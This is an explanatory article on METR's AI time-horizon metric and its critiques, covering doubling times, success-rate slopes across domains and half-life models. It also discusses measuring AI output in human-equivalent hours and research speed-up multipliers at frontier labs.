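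METR has also cited similar trends it found in other fields. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that these datasets share the faults of the original. Many of their human times are guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. Because the datasets share these faults, their similar trends are poor evidence that the faults are harmless.

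The remark about training is the most serious one because it casts doubt on the trend in time horizons as well as their level. If developers train their models mainly on tasks that a program can score, horizons on those tasks will rise faster than ability on other tasks, and the error will grow with each generation of models instead of canceling. The comparison of messy and tidy tasks is some evidence against this, but even METR's messier tasks had automatic scoring.

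### What the number does not mean

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends on them. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as having a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which refers to the time human contractors take. On tasks that AI systems complete successfully, METR finds them typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

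The horizon measures how hard a task a model can finish, and METR states explicitly that it does not measure autonomy. The other misreading is that a model with a five-hour horizon can work unattended for five hours. A model might run for a whole day and produce nothing useful, or finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes and then need someone to check it.

A long task is also different from many short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

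The time horizon also doesn't convert directly into time saved. Measuring how much faster a programmer works with a given model requires recording how long the programmer spends writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the output. In its January note, METR suggests using screen recordings or logs from coding tools. A programmer who has to step in half as often may still save little time if each remaining failure takes longer to resolve.

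### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's record with longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months of the 2025 paper. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old one. *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at about tenfold a year when Time Horizon 1.1 came out, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which METR had not found as of November.

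Models also matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on most of its coding and optimization tasks. This makes human time harder to use as a reference, because finding the models' limit requires tasks that they fail but some people can still finish.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2031. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in September 2027. The doubling time summarizes the past six years well but is a much less reliable guide to the next two. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four growth curves that fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers the exponential, which fitted its 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

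Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

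Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' ECI scores, and 26.7 hours at 80% success is far more than METR's update supports. If the usual four- to sixfold ratio still holds, 27 hours at 50% implies only about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%. The gap is smaller at the 50% level. The OpenAI report that Naam uses estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's 27 hours is roughly 7 to 14 times as long as those tasks, which is within the range that separated contractors from maintainers in METR's experiment.

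Naam's point about reliability still holds after these corrections. Succeeding at nearly half of three-hour tasks but only four in five 12-minute tasks implies a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length, flatter than in the worked example. Anyone who estimates an 80% horizon by multiplying the 50% horizon by a standard factor will therefore be too optimistic about everyday work.

The update's results on judgment bear more directly on Witkin's worry about training. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but when one fails every task, the logistic model can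 give only an upper limit on its horizon. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is easiest to apply where a program can check for success within minutes, and hardest for something like choosing a new research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

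## Does an hour of human time mean the same across tasks?

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a software task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. Other researchers found similar cases when they compared horizons across kinds of work.

### Along the range

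In Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model, a task's difficulty is the sum of the average difficulty of tasks that take humans the same time, a shift shared by its family of similar tasks, and a remainder specific to the task. The average follows a flexible curve that never falls as human time rises. The probability of success then depends on ability minus difficulty, as in the logistic success model, with the same slope for all 26 AI systems.

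The model also accounts for correlation between repeated runs of the same system on the same task. If these runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. The later runs therefore add little information, and the model gives them less weight.

Suppose a system succeeds on half of 3-minute tasks. On METR's straight line, with a typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, it would succeed on 12% of 30-minute tasks. The fitted curve is nearly flat between those lengths, so the system would succeed on almost as many 30-minute tasks as 3-minute ones, and a small gain in ability could move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Moving the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger gain because the curve is steep over that range.

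To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their model did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the period around GPT-4, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two models give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch distorts comparisons among older models more than it distorts current horizons. There could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those in the suite, and a straight-line model would not detect it.

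They propose two checks for any unit that ties ability to an outside quantity such as time:

- *Predictiveness* asks whether the outside quantity predicts how hard a task is for AI. If one system's horizon is much longer than another's but it does hardly better on tasks of either length, the long jump in the horizon reflects a small gain.
- *Comparability* asks whether equal jumps mean the same everywhere. If human time predicts difficulty well in one part of the range and badly in another, doubling the horizon means different things in the two parts.

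METR's software tasks pass the first check overall but fail it for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so they also fail the second. A system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks of every length. Both checks depend on the tasks resembling real work and the human times being sound, and Witkin disputes both assumptions.

Even where the curve is steep, it gives only the average difficulty for each length, and some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* criticizes METR's 80% horizons for this reason, arguing that they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. A random mix of one-hour tasks will include some that are far harder than typical, so someone who wants a model to complete 80% of the tasks they give it will have to choose shorter ones.

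### Across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's driving software. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and mathematics contests, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tests of computer use, which required a model to operate websites and desktop programs. Computer use was improving about as fast but was about two years behind.

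A short horizon in a new domain can come from a single weak skill. The paper on OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, examined 550 failures and found that the model had clicked in the wrong place in more than 75% of them. An hour of office work takes many clicks, so a model that clicks inaccurately has a short horizon even if it plans the work well. A better tool for clicking could lengthen the horizon greatly without any improvement in planning.

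For driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. By this measure, Tesla's time horizon doubled only about every 20 months. The figure may not represent automated driving in general, because METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the data to measure it.

The method failed on video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. When METR counted only the part of each video that a question was about, the link with difficulty was still too weak to distinguish from zero. These results don't directly test human time as a unit, because a person can skip through an hour of footage in a few minutes and METR had no timings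 of people answering the questions. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job was a poor guide to its difficulty.

METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because human time then predicts difficulty too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28, so a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would still succeed on 54% of two-hour tasks.

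On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, AI models' success rates fell much faster as human time increased than they did on METR's own tasks. For the rates of decline to match, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. It suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length.

When METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it could not estimate the slope, so it assumed 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On LiveCodeBench, where METR could compare the two methods, assuming the slope made horizons too long at high scores and so exaggerated progress. The human times were also rough, and for one mathematics benchmark they came from a single researcher's attempts at 28 problems. The study is good evidence that horizons differ greatly between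 domains, but much weaker evidence for any particular ratio between them.

### A flatter curve for everyday work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much broader range of work. They drew 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. All the tasks involved text, and GPT-4 had judged that a language model could cut the time they take by at least 10%. They collected about 12,000 examples of these tasks and gave each to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the work then estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

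The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and the length of the task made little difference. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, so if the models have a 60% chance of success on one task, they have a 53% chance on a task ten times as long. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the slope is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of the minimum that METR's rule requires for calculating a horizon.

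The slope also varied between occupations. It was steepest for personal care and service, at 0.39 per tenfold increase, which is still less than half of METR's minimum. In about half of the job families it was indistinguishable from zero. For computer and mathematical jobs it was 0.29, close to the average, so METR's focus on software skills doesn't fully explain why its results differ from those of Mertens and colleagues.

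They considered several other explanations for why their curve was flatter than METR's. Their data contain few of the very short tasks that models almost always complete, but leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data made its curve only slightly flatter. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Combining models of different ability could also flatten the curve, but curves for individual models were mostly just as flat.

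They think the most likely reason is the kind of task. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer that a program can check, while many of theirs are open-ended. The format of their tasks may also contribute. Each prompt contained all the information needed and asked for no more than 700 words. In a real job, a worker may spend part of a 20-hour task finding files and talking to colleagues, and may include that time in an estimate even though the model never had to do that work.

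### One improvement, several doubling times

A flat curve has an odd effect on measures of progress. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models in the survey went from about 60% success to 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half. The log-odds rose from 0.41 to 0.85, a gain of 0.44 in 15 months. To express this as growth in task length, one divides by the slope:

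$$\text{doubling time} = 15 \text{ months} \times \frac{\text{slope per doubling}}{0.44}$$

The result depends heavily on which slope one uses:

| Slope per doubling | Source of the slope | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Survey of labor-market tasks | 2.8 months |
| 0.33 | METR's data, as refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 11 months |
| 0.6 | METR's own average | 20 months |

(The two slopes for METR's data differ by nearly a factor of two, possibly because a single curve for models of very different ability is flatter than the curve for each model.)

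With all their data, Mertens and colleagues get a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, but the same improvement would count as one doubling in 20 months if success fell as steeply with task length as it does on METR's tasks. In the survey, success falls so slowly with task length that a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. Over 15 months, the task length at which the best models succeed 60% of the time grew from 1.5 hours to about 65 hours, although their chance of success on any given task rose by only about ten percentage points.

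Horizons on such a flat curve also depend enormously on the chosen success level. Averaged over all 41 models, the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours and, if extended to very short tasks, 80% at about three seconds. These horizons are also very sensitive to errors. If slightly more generous raters increased the success rate by one percentage point, the horizon would lengthen by about 40%, compared with about 5% at METR's slope.

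For these reasons, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. Failure rates in their data halve only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The two measures even disagree about where progress is fastest:

| Quality of the answer | Task length doubles every | Failure rate halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 2.7 months | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 2.4 months | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
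| Better than an average worker's | 1.6 months | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

Models are improving fastest at the most demanding standard when progress is measured by task length, but slowest when it is measured by failure rate. Success rates are more useful to an employer who wants to know how many more answers will be usable next year. Mertens and colleagues project that these rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues. Measured by task length, the same projection is an increase of several hundred thousand times.

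### Why longer tasks are harder at all

One explanation is that a longer task has more steps that can go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the system's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. A system with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

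The half-life model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 17% to 25% across models. This suggests that success falls off somewhat more gradually than the half-life model predicts. People's success fell off more gradually still. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, far more than the half-life model would predict at 12 hours.

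The model may also explain why time works badly as a unit in some domains. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. A weak step need not ruin a written answer that a manager reads as a whole. Doubling the length of a task with a 60% success rate lowers that rate to 36% in the half-life model, 45% at METR's usual slope and 58% in the survey of labor-market tasks. The number of steps that an AI has to get right in an hour-long task seems to vary widely across domains.

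In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the claim that the failure rate is constant. In a model that lets the rate change during a task, the fitted rate fell for every AI system, and even faster for people. This would mean that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether a system's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose a system has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. It completes 59% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would imply 35% at two hours, but the system completes 47%, because its successes come mostly from the easier half. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with time, even though it is constant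 within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that failure rates decline within a task.

Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, using chains of small steps that each required an entry from a list. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. Longer chains came with longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to the level for short tasks.

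The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software projects. But the result shows that the same hours of human work can differ in difficulty for an AI system depending on whether they form one long task or several short ones. The first hour of a long task can be harder than the same work on its own, and splitting a project into parts, with someone checking the work in between, can make it easier.

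### Hours or doublings

A task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard, even if longer tasks are always harder. There is a good case that human time grows exponentially with difficulty, which would make the logarithm of the horizon the better scale for ability. People who differ in skill tend to differ in speed by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as able. Someone with none of the background for a task can need months of study to do what would otherwise take hours.

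Suppose each equal step in difficulty doubles the time a person needs. If a system improves by one step every seven months, its time horizon doubles every seven months. Its ability rises at a constant rate, and its horizon grows exponentially because human time grows exponentially with difficulty.

Measuring ability in plain hours also gives strange comparisons. The upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added seven hours to the horizon, nearly four times the gain over the six years from GPT-2 to o3. The horizon doubled 11.7 times in those six years and 1.3 times with the upgrade, a comparison much closer to how most people would judge the two gains.

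The argument for hours is that time is the real quantity, and that intuition may underestimate large differences in ability, just as our senses compress brightness and loudness. Employers pay by the hour, and METR describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor, meaning work in which each part builds on earlier parts. Replacing two months of such work rather than one would matter a great deal to a company, but a logarithmic scale counts that difference the same as going from one second to two.

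This is a strong argument about the size of the jobs that AI can take on, but it doesn't show that ability grows in proportion to hours. If ability did grow that way, a mathematician would be thousands of times better at mathematics than a schoolchild, because some problems would take the child thousands of times as long. The logarithm of task length is a better measure of ability on METR's tasks, because each doubling in length lowers the log-odds of success by roughly the same amount, except in the flat stretch.

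A result from Nguyen and Fithian supports this. Their model gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their model's own horizons do. METR's graph may therefore work better as a graph of ability than of time. If so, its straight line on a logarithmic axis shows ability rising steadily, and only the hours grow exponentially. The recent fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is an acceleration on either scale.

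### Predicting human time, or replacing it

Timing people is expensive, so researchers have tried to infer human time from the results of AI systems. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used data on which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty, then used METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into minutes. On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time.

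They then predicted times for tasks outside METR's set. On Cybench, a collection of security puzzles from competitions, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the fastest human time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from the task descriptions, ranked the puzzles roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. Liu and colleagues left out puzzles that no model had solved, because a task's difficulty can't be estimated precisely if every model fails it. The method therefore cannot predict human times for tasks that current models cannot solve, which are the times METR most needs.

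BRIDGE found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original figure. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because BRIDGE uses METR's timings to set its scale. The method also assumes that the conversion from difficulty to minutes holds in new domains. In the labor-market survey, a 10-hour task is hardly harder for AI than a one-hour task, so the method would predict similar human times for both. Its estimates would reflect difficulty for AI and could be far from the time people take.

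Another option is to measure tasks by the number of tokens a model uses to finish them, instead of by human time. This would need no human volunteers, and a computer can count tokens exactly. But models differ in how much they write and in how they divide text into tokens, so the unit would need a fixed reference model that can complete the task. Even a single model doesn't use a fixed number of tokens per step. In Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B used 144 tokens per step on chains of 24 steps and 195 on chains of 48. On sets of unrelated calculations, the number per step fell slightly as the set grew longer.

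## Counting AI output in workers and labor hours

A time horizon describes how hard a task a system can finish, but not how much work it does. People measure the amount of work in workers or in human-equivalent hours. One human-equivalent hour is AI output that would have taken a person one hour. As with the time horizon, the system's own running time doesn't count. A system that finishes 82,800 ten-minute tasks produces 13,800 human-equivalent hours, about seven years of full-time work, even if it fails at every task that would take a person an afternoon. Another system might finish a single month-long project and produce 167 human-equivalent hours.

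### Three ways to get the number

The most direct method multiplies the number of completed tasks by the hours a person would have needed for each. Companies rarely time people on everyday work, so language models usually estimate those hours. Epoch AI did this for 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each accepted change without AI, and Epoch AI used the median. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors completed at least 24 hours of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The three models mostly agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

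The second method divides the tokens that AI systems write by the tokens a person produces in an hour. Token counts are easy to collect and have grown sharply. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But the result depends heavily on how human output is measured. Suppose agents write a million tokens in a day, and a token is about three quarters of a word. If a person thinks in words at speaking pace, 150 a minute, they produce 12,000 tokens an hour, so the agents did about 83 hours of work. If a person's output is instead 100 lines of finished code in an eight-hour day, at ten tokens a line, the same agents did 8,000 hours of work. Both estimates ignore whether the tokens were useful, and a wordier model counts as more workers.

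Forecasters often multiply the number of copies of a model that can run at once by the speed of each copy, because they can estimate both from a company's chips before the model exists. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expected that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a company running 200,000 copies of an AI coder in March 2027. The scenario equates these to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million top coders at normal speed.

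OpenAI publishes a similar count based on how long its agents run, which is an input, without adjusting for how fast they work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a figure of 5.7 per researcher for October, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which was published in November.

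A survey in the November report gives some indication of what an agent-workday is worth. In it, 101 people said what share of their team they would give up, in theory, to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents match 100 without them, each of the 60 gains the equivalent of two thirds of a colleague. Dividing that by 5.7 makes an agent-workday worth about 12% of a human one. This estimate is very rough, since the question was hypothetical and people might give up their least useful colleagues first, but it is far below 100%.

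### The cost of checking

OpenAI's 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks in October, mentioned earlier, includes only tasks that the agents finished without anyone stepping in. The rate was 23% in March. Over the same months, the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

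Suppose a company makes 10,000 attempts at three-hour tasks. With 46% success, the agents finish 4,600 of them and earn 13,800 human-equivalent hours. Somebody has to find out which 4,600 they are:

| Checking per attempt | Net hours at 46% success | Net hours at 23% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,800 | 6,900 |
| 20 minutes | about 10,500 | about 3,600 |
| 1 hour | 3,800 | −3,100 |

When an attempt fails, a person does the task as before, so the company loses only the time spent checking. If checking takes an hour per attempt, the company loses time overall in March but saves time in October, although the credited hours only double. At a 46% success rate, it breaks even when checking takes 83 minutes.

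The credited total also depends on which tasks the company picks. An attempt at a six-hour task with a 35% chance of success is credited with 2.1 hours on average, compared with 1.4 hours for a three-hour task with a 46% chance. A manager judged on credited hours would therefore delegate longer tasks, which fail more often and usually take longer to check.

The example makes two favorable assumptions, that the reviewer catches every failure and that nobody helps the agent along the way. In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

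### Hours credited and hours saved

The most direct evidence on time saved comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. According to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks from their normal work on large, mature open-source projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Much of the code that the AI wrote would have earned credited hours, even though using AI lost time overall.

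That result applies to the models of early 2025. METR tried to repeat the trial but considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). Some who joined held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Both effects make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably measure the time per task for people who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

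Because these trials are so hard to run, researchers have turned to records of work people did with AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to assess 100,000 conversations. It estimated that the average task would take about an hour and a half without AI and that AI saved 80% of the time, a fivefold speedup. The estimate left out time people spent checking or fixing the result outside the conversation.

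METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026. METR had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, counting abandoned and rejected work as zero. It measured the actual time by adding up every ten-minute window in which the person had typed something. The ratio of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

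METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but they tended to be too high. They were based on a generic engineer, while METR's staff are quick at the work they specialize in. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up for a few days of work, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for the others, and METR could not tell how valuable the additional work was.

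Demand for the work probably matters most when counting AI output in labor hours. People give AI many jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building small, nonessential tools. Such jobs made up 27% of the work that staff did with Claude in an Anthropic survey cited by METR, and about 47% of the hours credited in a sample of eight code changes by one METR employee. If a tool would have taken 20 hours to build without AI, but nobody would have paid for more than two hours of work, crediting 20 hours overstates its value tenfold.

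Work that AI doesn't speed up also lowers the total. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. In eight hours, the researcher does 16 hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings, or 20 hours of work, a gain of 2.5 times. But the gain is that large only if every additional hour of coding is fully useful. If the job needs an hour of meetings for every hour of unaided coding, work that once took four hours of coding and four of meetings now takes five hours in total, and the gain is only 1.6 times.

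### Workers who can't replace one another

Economists who add up the labor of different people often use efficiency units. They weight each person's hours by how productive that person is compared with a standard worker, usually judged by pay:

$$L = \sum_i e_i h_i$$

Here *h* is a person's hours and *e* is their productivity. If a senior engineer earns twice as much as a junior one, each senior hour counts as two junior hours. The formula treats the workers as perfect substitutes, so enough hours from juniors can always replace the senior. This assumption often fails. In a 1992 study of American wages, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy used efficiency units within groups of workers but treated college and high-school graduates as only partial substitutes for each other.

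For AI, even a single value of *e* is hard to find. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, the writing of code that serves models to users. An agent-hour would therefore be worth about three times as much in one job as in the other, for the same model in the same company. If a system can't do a task at all, more hours of it don't help. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a system on the same task mostly all succeed or all fail, so a hundred copies of one model working on a hard problem are much less useful than a hundred engineers with different ideas.

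Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic argument against adding up labor in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He accepted that people and months are interchangeable for jobs like picking cotton, where workers can split the field and needn't talk to each other. Software is different because some steps have to wait for others and because everyone has to coordinate. The number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team:

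$$\text{pairs} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. People who already know a project also have to spend time teaching new members. These are the reasons for Brooks's law, which is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Adding AI copies to a project causes less delay than adding people, because the copies start with the same general knowledge and a company can give them all the same project notes within seconds. But they still have to wait for experiments to finish, and they compete for the same chips. If 100 hours of a 1,000-hour project have to happen in sequence, a thousand agents working at human speed can't finish it in less than 100 hours, so the speedup is at most ten times. Faster agents can shorten the part of those 100 hours spent thinking, but not the part spent waiting for training runs. "A million workers" and "one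 worker at a million times the speed" are therefore different claims, even though both describe the same number of labor hours.

### From labor to research speed

Most forecasts that count AI researchers aim to predict how much faster AI will improve. They express this as a speed-up multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress that a company makes in one month with AI's help. Even optimistic forecasts put the multiplier far below the growth in labor. In *AI 2027*, 1.5 million coders speed up progress in algorithms only fourfold, because coding is one part of research and each additional coder adds less than the last.

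Published multipliers measure quite different things:

| What got faster | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that METR staff did with Claude Code | 1.5 to 13 times, as an upper limit |
| Code merged per day by Anthropic's contributors | 8 times |
| An Anthropic researcher's total output | more than 2 times |
| Anthropic's progress on well-defined benchmark tasks | 1.9 times |

The third figure is an inference from the second. Kwa (2026) concluded that, under standard economic models, producing eight times as much code means researchers have more than doubled their output. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree. The inference depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. A reply to Kwa's post points out that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and reading results, then even instant coding could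 only double the amount of code. Since the code grew eightfold, either researchers now do less other work for each line, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old.

A common formula in economics (Cobb-Douglas) fits the first view and multiplies the square roots of the amounts of the two kinds of work. If the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But this calculation works only if the lines of code are equally valuable. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, eight times the lines is only four times the real output of code, and research only doubles.

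The fourth figure, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measures the pace of model improvement rather than labor. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

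Surveys are a cheaper but less reliable source of multipliers. Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3, according to figures wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging their own speed. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

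Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI carries out. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time, and "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. If Claude took over 26% of the hours without requiring any human time, and people spent the time they gained on more of the same work, output would rise to 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times its previous level. Even this modest figure could be too high an estimate of what those tasks contribute, because the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and supervision takes human time.

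### Where the count works

Human-equivalent hours work best when people have already produced the same kind of output many times. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of its most active contributors and asked a model for a second estimate, and that both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, an agent that makes the training run 3% faster has done about 48 hours of work. The estimate includes work on failed ideas, which took up most of the contributors' time and which a judge reading only the final code could easily miss. The rate won't stay fixed, since gains may get harder to find as the record falls, and METR calls its estimate very uncertain.

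Outside such contests, the unit suits large numbers of separate tasks that are easy to check and that an employer would otherwise have hired people to do. The US Army, for example, hired people to do the calculations once counted in kilogirls. Sorting support tickets or watching training runs can come close to meeting these conditions. A manager can then subtract the time spent on instructions, checking and repairs from the total, and use the remaining hours to plan how many people to hire.

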